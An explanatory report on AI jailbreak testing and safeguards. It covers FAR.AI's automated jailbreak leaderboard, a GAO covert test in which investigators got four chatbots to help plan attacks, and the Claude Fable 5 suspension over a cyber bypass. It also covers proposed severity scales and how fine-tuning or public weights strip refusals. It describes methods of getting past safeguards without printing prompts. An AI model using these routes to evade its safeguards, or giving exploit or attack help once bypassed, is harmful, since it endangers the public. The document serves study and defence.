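The expert's combinations worked far more often than the random ones. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's worked, compared with about 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and about 2%. But both kinds of attack did well in largely the same areas, so even a crude search showed where these models were weak.

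The pattern across areas fits AISI's findings. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The expert's combinations produced ten universal biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 but none against the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

The dollar figures need more careful reading than the counts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in cyber, its weakest area, at $24. An appendix in Timm and colleagues uses a different method, which allows for near-duplicate jailbreaks and the work of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. That method gives $206 for cyber, or $954 if the attacker skips the cheap first screening. In both cases, Grok's cheapest area to break is chemistry rather than cyber. The order of the models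 stays the same under every setting the team tried, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than any single price. All the prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

Automated judges scored the answers. People checked a sample of 600 and found that the judges had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a technique would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judges to record 75%. The misses probably cluster on borderline answers, which would make the effect smaller, but the true number of universal jailbreaks may well be higher than the table shows. All the real jailbreaks in the sample came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, so the check doesn't measure how often the judges miss jailbreaks of Claude or GPT.

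The judges checked whether answers were specific and relevant. They didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would help an attacker in practice, both of which affect how severe a bypass is.

### How to read "none found"

Zero successes in a random sample still allow for some successes in the population. Suppose that a share p of all possible attacks works and a tester draws n of them at random. The chance that every one fails is again (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set this chance to 5%:

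(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n random attacks all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, n is 1,000, which puts the upper limit at about 0.3%. This is well below the 1.8% found for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the 6.3% for Grok 4.5, so the difference between the two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000. If each combination was equally likely to enter the sample, a model with that many universal jailbreaks would still have about a 5% chance of passing the test. The team would need to test three million random combinations without a success to bring the limit down to one in a million.

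The 500 expert combinations don't tighten the bound, because a person chose them rather than sampling them at random. Against Grok and Gemini, the expert's choices succeeded far more often than random ones, so it is reassuring that they all failed against Claude and GPT, although we can't express that reassurance as a percentage.

The bound also covers only attacks built from these 67 techniques. FAR.AI excluded all methods that adapt to the target's responses, because running such searches across so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where attacks fixed in advance tend to stall. So the zero in their table is compatible with AISI's record of breaking every system it tests, because AISI's experts could adapt their attacks.

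An attacker may not need a universal jailbreak. A combination that works on half of the requests in an area counts as a failed attack here, but it could be enough for someone who needs only a few particular answers.

FAR.AI treats its test as a minimum standard. A model that fails is open to attacks that other developers already block, but passing is only weak evidence that a model's safeguards are strong.

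### The GAO's covert test

Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without the companies' knowledge, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO's report, GAO-27-108814, is dated 16 October 2026 and was released on 18 November.

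The GAO chose the four platforms because they were widely used. It wrote two scenarios, one involving mass casualties and the other economic harm, and randomly assigned two platforms to each. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators triggered safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. They got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing. After consulting experts and doing their own checks, they judged the resulting plans "largely viable".

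The GAO's discussion of more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies shows why averages mislead. The company's representatives said that about a third of the answers were harmless, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of the GAO replied that his team had still obtained the information it wanted.

The test gives much weaker evidence about real-world harm. The investigators didn't carry out the plans, and they changed some of their checks for safety reasons. They also used outside sources and their own experience to develop the plans. OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from everything else. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) adds that some of the platforms' answers contained factual errors.

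Anthropic's main objection was that the test had no comparison group. If people with only a search engine could have produced similar plans in the same time, the platforms would have added little. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any advantage in speed was outside its scope. The test therefore shows that the safeguards failed to withhold the information, but it did not measure how much the information would help a real attacker.

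The GAO's tests don't show which company has the best safeguards. The GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results didn't support comparisons between platforms, because they had faced different scenarios. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that the investigators used paid US accounts, which it treats as lower risk than free or foreign ones. The same requests from another kind of account might have met stricter safeguards.

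The GAO's success with Claude and ChatGPT is compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find any universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because the tests differed. The GAO tested earlier models, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, the GPT-5 series, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The GAO's investigators could also adjust their requests as they went, and they needed only enough answers for one scenario rather than a technique that worked on 75% of 72 requests.

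All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the test. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported more refusals and safer answers. That replay is a static test, since the requests were written for an older model. An investigator would have changed them for GPT-6 Astra, so the result is a poor guide to how the newer model would do if the covert test were repeated.

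### What to publish and who gets to test

Anyone who finds a jailbreak has to decide whom to tell. A full description lets other researchers check the result, but it also lets a novice copy the jailbreak. Testers have settled on different compromises.

The GAO named the four platforms but did not say which one produced which result, and it withheld its prompts. AISI usually omits model names. FAR.AI names the models and publishes a price for each, but withholds details of the attacks that worked. It gave the companies an unredacted version before publication and offers it on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers.

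Secrecy makes results harder to challenge. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic took the GAO's finding seriously but said it couldn't verify it. The public has even less information to check it with. Anonymous results also put little pressure on the developers with the weakest safeguards, because their customers can't identify them. Naming those developers creates that pressure but also shows attackers which ones to target first.

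In ordinary software security, a researcher often reports a flaw privately and publishes the details once the company has fixed it. AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have examined how far this approach could work for AI safeguards. However, a jailbreak may not have a complete fix. Because developers patch attacks that circulate widely, Timm and colleagues expect those copied word for word from public sources to work less well, but the underlying idea often still works in a new form. Private reporting also achieves less for downloadable weights, which the developer can't patch.

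Access is the other source of conflict. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. According to Davies, his team finds attacks, reports them and works with the companies to fix them. This lets companies fix weaknesses before outsiders learn of them. But because the work is voluntary, a company can refuse to take part, or withdraw if it dislikes the results.

Testers without an agreement have to use ordinary accounts, and their work looks like an attack. Under OpenAI's usage policies, an honest researcher who gets past its safeguards risks losing access. One company suspended a GAO investigator's account after the testing had ended. That would have been too late to keep the information from a real attacker, but a suspension could end the project of an independent researcher with a single account. Two other companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and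 GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault.

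## How severe a bypass is, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

The difficulty of finding a bypass is a poor guide to the harm it could do. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks because of a disagreement about how much harm a bypass could do. Afterwards, Anthropic and then an industry body proposed ways to score the severity of a bypass.

### From release to suspension

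Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first (ITPro, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior officials in the Trump administration (The Executive Brief, *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*).

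The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. It required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) explains that the department acted under the Export Administration Regulations. These rules normally govern exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

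Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Businesses with only American staff lost access too, and any software that called Fable 5 through the API could stop working.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier to block the reported technique.

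An order based on nationality was an odd response to a bypass that would have worked just as well for an American criminal. The order stopped such a person only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality.

### What each side claims

The accounts of 12 June conflict. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had not previously been told of a national security threat. IBTimes UK reports both claims. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source says Amodei's talks with the administration came after the company had learned that controls were coming. Both accounts could be true if the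 request and the refusal came during those talks.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, is closer to the government's version. CNAS writes that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. It also mentions reports of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies, while Anthropic's timeline covers only Amazon's.

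As evidence on the bypass's severity, Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model it tested, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

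This is relevant evidence, but the post doesn't give the number of attempts per model or the share of findings that were false. A weaker model that finds a flaw in 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of finding it at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9^20), so it "could" find the flaw, but an attacker would have to run it many times and pick out the real finding. Matching the examples in Amazon's report also doesn't establish the most that the technique could have unlocked, though Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models.

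Most of the outside support for Anthropic relies on information from Anthropic. The company shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both versions extraordinarily strong. That judgment covers the safeguards as a whole, which could be strong even if this bypass was serious.

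The government's public statements contain much less technical detail. Sacks objected that dismissing the jailbreak as not serious was out of character for a company that stresses safety, but this objection did not address what the bypass could do. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but he gave no finding on severity, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Anthropic had complained on 12 June that it had no detailed written explanation of the government's position.

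All three parties had interests at stake. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider, but also a competitor. It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative, since Politico reported that the government had asked for feedback on the model. The administration had already clashed with Anthropic over AI regulation and the use of its models in surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's account of the bypass is the more detailed and, on the published evidence, probably right in substance, but nobody outside the dispute has published a test that would confirm it.

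### Minor, narrow and universal bypasses

Anthropic sorts bypasses by how far they reach past the classifier's boundary. A minor jailbreak reaches only into the classifier margin, or sometimes into ambiguous behaviour. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic typically rates its severity low to moderate because the attacker can do little else with it. Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which unblock a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

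By this classification, Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to 30 June to be minor. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak by then, and Timm and colleagues didn't find one when they searched. They didn't find one for GPT-5.6 Sol either, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a universal jailbreak that got that model to help with cyberattacks.

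Ranking jailbreaks by severity requires measuring what the attacker gains as well as the jailbreak's reach. A universal jailbreak of a weak model might unlock a thousand answers that anyone could find with a search engine, while a narrow jailbreak of a strong model might unlock one working attack on software used in most of the world's banks.

### Two scales for scoring severity

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic explicitly modelled the idea on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

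In November, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two scales as strikingly similar and suggests, without confirmation, that Anthropic helped develop both.

Both scales cover only cyber bypasses and use four axes. Two concern what the bypass gives an attacker, and two concern how easily people can obtain and use it.

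| Axis | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: nothing beyond existing tools. 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | 0: nothing beyond existing models and tools. 3: about what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Breadth, or scope | 0: works on a single vulnerability. Higher: works on more targets, tasks or types of attack | 0: works for one action or target. 3: works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
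| Ease of weaponisation, or deployment | Higher when the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with language models | 0: a skilled person has to steer it. 3: a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | 0: takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret. Top score: already public, or as good as public | 0: takes heavy spending on computing, privileged access or special infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up |

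Capability gain, the first axis, concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation, the third, concerns expertise in handling language models. A bypass could help an expert hacker a great deal but still require weeks of careful prompting.

In Anthropic's draft, the four scores add up to an initial level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0, whatever the other axes would have shown. Raters may raise the initial level but may never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

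- one output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software;
- the developer has no fix available soon;
- the bypass combines with other unfixed ones to create a materially worse risk.

Adding scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk. The expected harm from a bypass depends roughly on what it adds to an attack multiplied by how many people can use it. If each point on any axis triples the risk, one more point for capability gain and one more for discoverability raise the total by two and the risk ninefold. But a bypass that adds nothing to an attack should have a risk of zero however many people can use it. No sum of points can express multiplication by zero, so the rule that stops the scoring covers this case.

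The Forum groups its axes into severity and likelihood and adds the two to get a rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling, so a large gain keeps the rating from falling too low and a small one keeps it from rising too high. Without a rule like this, a plain sum would rank some bypasses in the wrong order. For example, a bypass that scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other axes totals 10, although it gives a large number of people only a slight advantage. One that scores 3 for gain and 1 on each of the others totals just 6, even though it gives a few people nearly everything an unprotected model could do.

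The largest difference between the scales is at the top of the capability axis, where Anthropic's highest score depends on how much the output would help an expert do serious damage, while the Forum's depends on how close the bypassed model comes to the same model without safeguards. A complete bypass of an old or weak model could therefore fit the Forum's descriptions of both a 3 and a 0, since the model may be no better than free tools even without safeguards. The Forum's general principle suggests a score of 0, but the final version could state this outright.

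A zero on the Forum's scale means the developer should deal with the bypass through ordinary measures, such as its usage policies and the usual ratings for software flaws, though the bypass may still be harmful. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a bypass that gets a model to flood a website with traffic until the site fails. Attackers can already buy such attacks on the black market, so the bypass scores above zero only if the model's attack is better than the ones for sale.

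Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. No revised version had appeared by 4 December.

Under these rules, the dispute over Amazon's finding narrows largely to whether other available tools could have found the same vulnerabilities. According to Axios, Anthropic officials told the administration that the technique was relatively simple and that other models could do the same. If the comparison with other models is right, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline rates CJS-0. If even one of the vulnerabilities was beyond other available tools, the capability gain is no longer zero, and the technique's simplicity raises the score because simple techniques are easier to find and use. Anthropic drafted the scale during and after the dispute, so it's no surprise that the scale gives so much weight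 to the company's best argument, though the argument is still a good one.

### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component that a vast number of Java programs use. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic uses it to show how the same output can receive very different scores.

If somebody had bypassed a model's safeguards in December 2021 and got it to find the flaw when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large. The attacker would have had a way into a huge number of servers, and nobody would have known to defend against it. The breadth might have been zero if the technique found only this flaw. But raters could still have raised the final level, because a new critical flaw in widely used software is the first listed reason for doing so.

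Suppose somebody used the same bypass today and got the same answer from the model. Every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the baseline is higher and the capability gain is zero. Scoring would stop there, and the bypass would be rated CJS-0.

Older scoring systems can miss this. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, uses a formula with no term for other tools. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* defines the score as

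10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of vendors whose models the technique affects, BM is the share of models it affects, and RT is the share of subject areas to which an attacker can adapt it. FD is the output's average fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the prohibited content. In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. The Log4Shell answer would get the same score today as in 2021.

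The two scores can move in opposite directions. If 0DIN's example technique worked on all five vendors and all ten models, its 0DIN score would rise to 8.4. But evidence that many models give the same answer tends to lower a score based on capability gain. 0DIN's score is useful for measuring how widespread a weakness is, and a developer fixing a weakness could reasonably want both scores.

### Who sets the baseline

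The score depends so heavily on the baseline that whoever chooses the baseline has a lot of power over the result. Anthropic's draft compares a bypass with tools such as scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources". This leaves open, among other things, whether the baseline should include a rival's model that refuses the request but can be bypassed cheaply. Timm and colleagues estimate that bypassing Grok 4.5 costs $58. Including such models would let one company's weak safeguards make everyone else's bypasses look less serious, but excluding them would leave out something attackers can easily get.

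For many cyber misuse requests, a bypass of a closed model may also add little to what an attacker can get by downloading an open-weight model. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer to 44% of 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%. These figures don't measure the quality of the answers, though, and an expert answer from a better model still adds something to a poor answer from a free one.

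The choice of baseline user matters just as much. Anthropic's capability axis measures whether the output helps experts "and not only novices". A bypass that turned thousands of beginners into competent attackers but taught experts nothing could therefore score low on this axis, and only the other axes could raise its overall rating. An expert baseline suits attacks where skill is scarce and a few people do most of the damage, but a novice baseline would be better where the number of attackers matters more.

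A developer that scores bypasses of its own model has an incentive to choose a generous baseline. It could publish the tools it compared, the number of attempts each one had and the rate of false findings, so that others could repeat the test. A government institute such as CAISI could also run the comparison itself. This would supply the kind of comparison the GAO's covert test lacked.

Such a comparison also takes time. Commerce acted about a day after Jassy reportedly alerted officials, while Anthropic published its results 18 days after the order. Anthropic's draft sets no default rating for a bypass whose capability gain is still unknown. Assuming the worst would let one unverified report shut down a service with hundreds of millions of users, but a dangerous bypass would stay open during testing if the default assumed no gain. A reasonable compromise might be to temporarily block the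 affected type of request, which a developer can do on a hosted model much faster than it can retrain a classifier. Even a settled score wouldn't determine when a government may order a suspension, because neither scale sets a level for that decision.

### When low scores combine

Suppose an attack has two steps that no available tool can do. One bypass unblocks the first step and another unblocks the second. If raters judge each bypass on its own by whether it lets somebody complete the attack, each has a capability gain of zero, because the attacker is still stuck on the other step. An attacker with both bypasses can complete the attack.

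Anthropic's draft allows for this by letting raters raise the level when findings combine. But scoring stops at zero, so a team that closes CJS-0 reports without keeping them will have no record of the first bypass when the second arrives. Developers would have to keep low-rated bypasses on file and test them together, which gets difficult quickly because 50 open findings form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Even then, the bypass that completes a combination may work on another company's model, and the developer may not know about it.

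Scoring each step separately would avoid some of these zeros, but it would also give high scores to many bypasses that never lead to an attack.

None of the four axes directly measures which data and systems a model can access, either. As Kumari describes Microsoft's view, an incident's severity depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not on the technique alone. The same bypass is worse in an AI agent with access to a company's customer records than in a chatbot that can only write text. A business that connects a model to its own systems therefore can't simply adopt the developer's rating.

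### Whether cyber scoring works for biology

The four axes would make sense for biological misuse, but the scores would need new definitions. Biological safeguards are largely meant to stop novices, so a capability axis centred on experts would miss the main threat. Breadth is also less informative, because a bypass that helped with only one dangerous pathogen would score close to zero, even though one pathogen may be all an attacker needs.

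The baseline is also harder to measure. A tester can check whether another model finds a software flaw by running it on the same code in an isolated environment. Researchers testing whether an answer helps a novice grow or modify a pathogen would have to compare people working with and without the model in a laboratory. This takes much longer, and nobody could responsibly run the full experiment for the most dangerous pathogens.

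A moving baseline also affects software and biological risks differently. Once a software flaw is public, the software's owners can patch it, so the danger tends to fall along with the capability gain. Nobody can patch the human body in the same way. If instructions for a dangerous pathogen leaked onto the internet, the capability gain from a bypass that revealed them would fall towards zero while the danger stayed high. A developer that used the score to decide what to block might then stop blocking the instructions, which would make them easier to find, understand and use.

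*JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes how 0DIN's approach extends to chemical and biological threats, with scoring modules that each rate from 0 to 100 how much prohibited content a model's answer contains. Testers can use the modules straight away because they need no laboratory or baseline. But the modules can also give a high score to an answer that only repeats information found in a university library.

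## Safeguards under further training and after the weights are public

A jailbreak changes only the input, so the developer of a hosted model can respond by adding a new classifier. Someone who can train the model further doesn't need a clever request, because they can change how the model answers a plain one. Whether a safeguard survives depends partly on whose computers are used for the training, and partly on whether the safeguard keeps the model from learning dangerous material or only stops it from sharing what it knows.

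### Why refusal training comes undone

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text in datasets that can contain trillions of tokens. Refusal training comes later, uses far less data, and is unlikely to erase the facts the model would need to answer the requests it refuses.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues that calls the result of fine-tuning a "wrapper", a thin layer of new behaviour over abilities that stay much the same. An attacker who trains the model again has to remove only the wrapper, which is much faster than teaching a model chemistry.

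OpenAI has shown that further training can remove nearly all of a model's refusals with little loss of capability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, but it still answered difficult science questions about as well as before. By contrast, the attacks that disguised answers to get past Anthropic's classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy by at least a third.

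O'Brien and colleagues cite 2023 work by Qi and colleagues, among others, as evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can also undo safeguards. A hospital that adapts a model to its medical notes could therefore make the model less safe without intending to or noticing.

By 2026, removing refusals from a downloaded model took almost no skill. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that Financial Times journalists used a free tool to strip the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes on ordinary hardware. The tool's creator claims that people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models altered with the same general technique, up from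 about 600 in 2024.

These counts show that most users don't need to remove safeguards themselves, because somebody has already done it and posted the altered model. The counts don't measure how capable the altered models are or how many people use them for harm.

### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

In a hosted fine-tuning service, the provider trains a private copy of the model on the customer's examples and keeps the weights, so it can intervene before training, after training and while the customer uses the copy.

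Before training, the provider can run a classifier over the uploaded examples and reject the harmful ones. This stops crude attempts, but harmless data, which the classifier would accept, can also weaken refusals. Attackers can also disguise harmful data, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists reliable detection of disguised data as an unsolved problem. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that fine-tuning through a closed service or on open weights can produce models that comply with any request.

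Training data can look clean and still make a model unsafe, so the provider also needs to test the finished copy. If the copy refuses all of 300 harmful test requests, then by the rule of three its failure rate on similar requests is probably below 1%. But a customer may have removed refusals in only one subject. If the 300 requests are split equally among 30 subjects, a copy that answers every request in one subject and refuses the rest still refuses 290, or 96.7%. It would pass a test that only requires an overall refusal rate of 95%. Comparing the copy with the original model in each subject would reveal the problem, as long as the test includes the subject the customer chose.

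The provider can also keep its classifiers running. A classifier that reads text is a separate model, so the customer's training doesn't change it, and it can still block dangerous answers from a copy that no longer refuses anything. But a customer who controls part of the training may be able to teach the copy to disguise its answers, which would make them harder for the classifier to detect.

Linear probes need more care because they read the main model's internal activations, which fine-tuning can change. A probe may therefore work less well on the fine-tuned copy than on the original model. The provider would probably have to check the probe again for each customer's version, which would add work to a safeguard that otherwise takes few resources.

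A service like this can also serve as a trial run before a developer publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer would then usually leave the training data unrestricted, since the purpose is to see what people will do once they have the weights. Malicious customers would have little reason to disguise their data, and the developer could watch what they try and change its plans before the release. This only works if attackers take part in the trial, and an attacker who expects the weights to be public in a month has a good reason to wait.

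### What a download leaves behind

A developer can publish safety filters along with the weights, but nobody has to run them. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) acknowledges that the model sometimes complies with harmful requests phrased indirectly or as role-play, and it advises businesses to add their own filters. This is good advice for a company protecting its chatbot from hostile customers, but the filters don't stop an attacker who runs the model without them.

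Publishing the weights also removes account checks, logs and bans. An attacker can make any number of attempts without anyone knowing and save the exact version of the model on which an attempt worked.

Hardware still limits who can run the largest models. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and even its compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a home computer has. But companies rent out machines with that much memory, and several also host Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab runs a fine-tuning service for it. Any checks on that service apply only to people who use it, and a customer who fails them can still download the model.

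Some open models also have few refusals to remove when they are released. On 23 July 2026, the UK's AISI and the US government's CAISI published a joint test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). The model's safeguards didn't block the development of exploits or offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

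In an open release, only mitigations in the weights themselves can hinder an attacker. Refusal training is in the weights, but an attacker can remove it within minutes, so developers and researchers have tried to make models that lack the dangerous knowledge or resist attempts to train it back in.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model is never trained on a subject, it has no hidden knowledge of that subject for an attacker to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on the full collection and others on versions without material on dangerous biology.

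The filter had two stages. A simple search first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The other documents, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

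The team tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on that version.

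The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. A step is one small update of the weights based on a batch of examples. The filtered models resisted this attack better than models with safeguards added after training, by more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly defeated the added safeguards but didn't restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

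Filtering seems to have done little harm to general ability. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on tests of other subjects and of common sense. But they deliberately set the filters to remove too much rather than too little, and they warn that this could affect a model in ways that standard tests don't measure.

The method fails when somebody supplies the missing facts. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and put the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could use facts from the prompt that they hadn't learned. An attacker may be able to get around the filter in the same way by connecting such a model to a search engine.

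O'Brien and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems to, because anyone who can find the right paper for the model can also read it. That is true of a single fact in a single summary, but the argument is less convincing for a novice who has found twenty papers and can't tell which of them matter or how they fit together, since a language model is good at explaining them. But a model that knows nothing about a subject may also be bad at searching for information about it, as people are. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

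Circuit breaking is extra training that scrambles a model's internal activations when a forbidden subject comes up. Adding this second safeguard to filtered models mostly stopped them from using the facts supplied in the summaries. But none of the defences held when the team combined supplied facts with fine-tuning.

It is also unclear how well the results carry over to the most capable models. Inkling has about 140 times as many parameters as the models in this study. A larger model may need stricter filtering because it can learn more from a few stray documents or work out a missing fact from permitted ones.

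OpenAI got a discouraging result with gpt-oss after filtering its training data for dangerous biology and cutting several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues found no substantial difference in biological skill between gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data hadn't been cut in this way. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything that contained the listed terms. Cutting a collection of biology papers by half still leaves a great many of them, and the same facts tend to appear in more than one paper.

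Filtering also works better for knowledge than for behaviour. When other teams removed toxic and hateful text from training data, their models sometimes became easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be rude or compliant without any specialised facts, so removing a small set of documents would not prevent this behaviour. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from relatively few documents, and a filter can find most of them.

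Cybersecurity knowledge is harder to separate from general skills, because knowing how to attack a program overlaps with what a good programmer needs to know. In October 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger open-weight model. The company had removed cyber-related data from its training while trying to keep general coding skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures.

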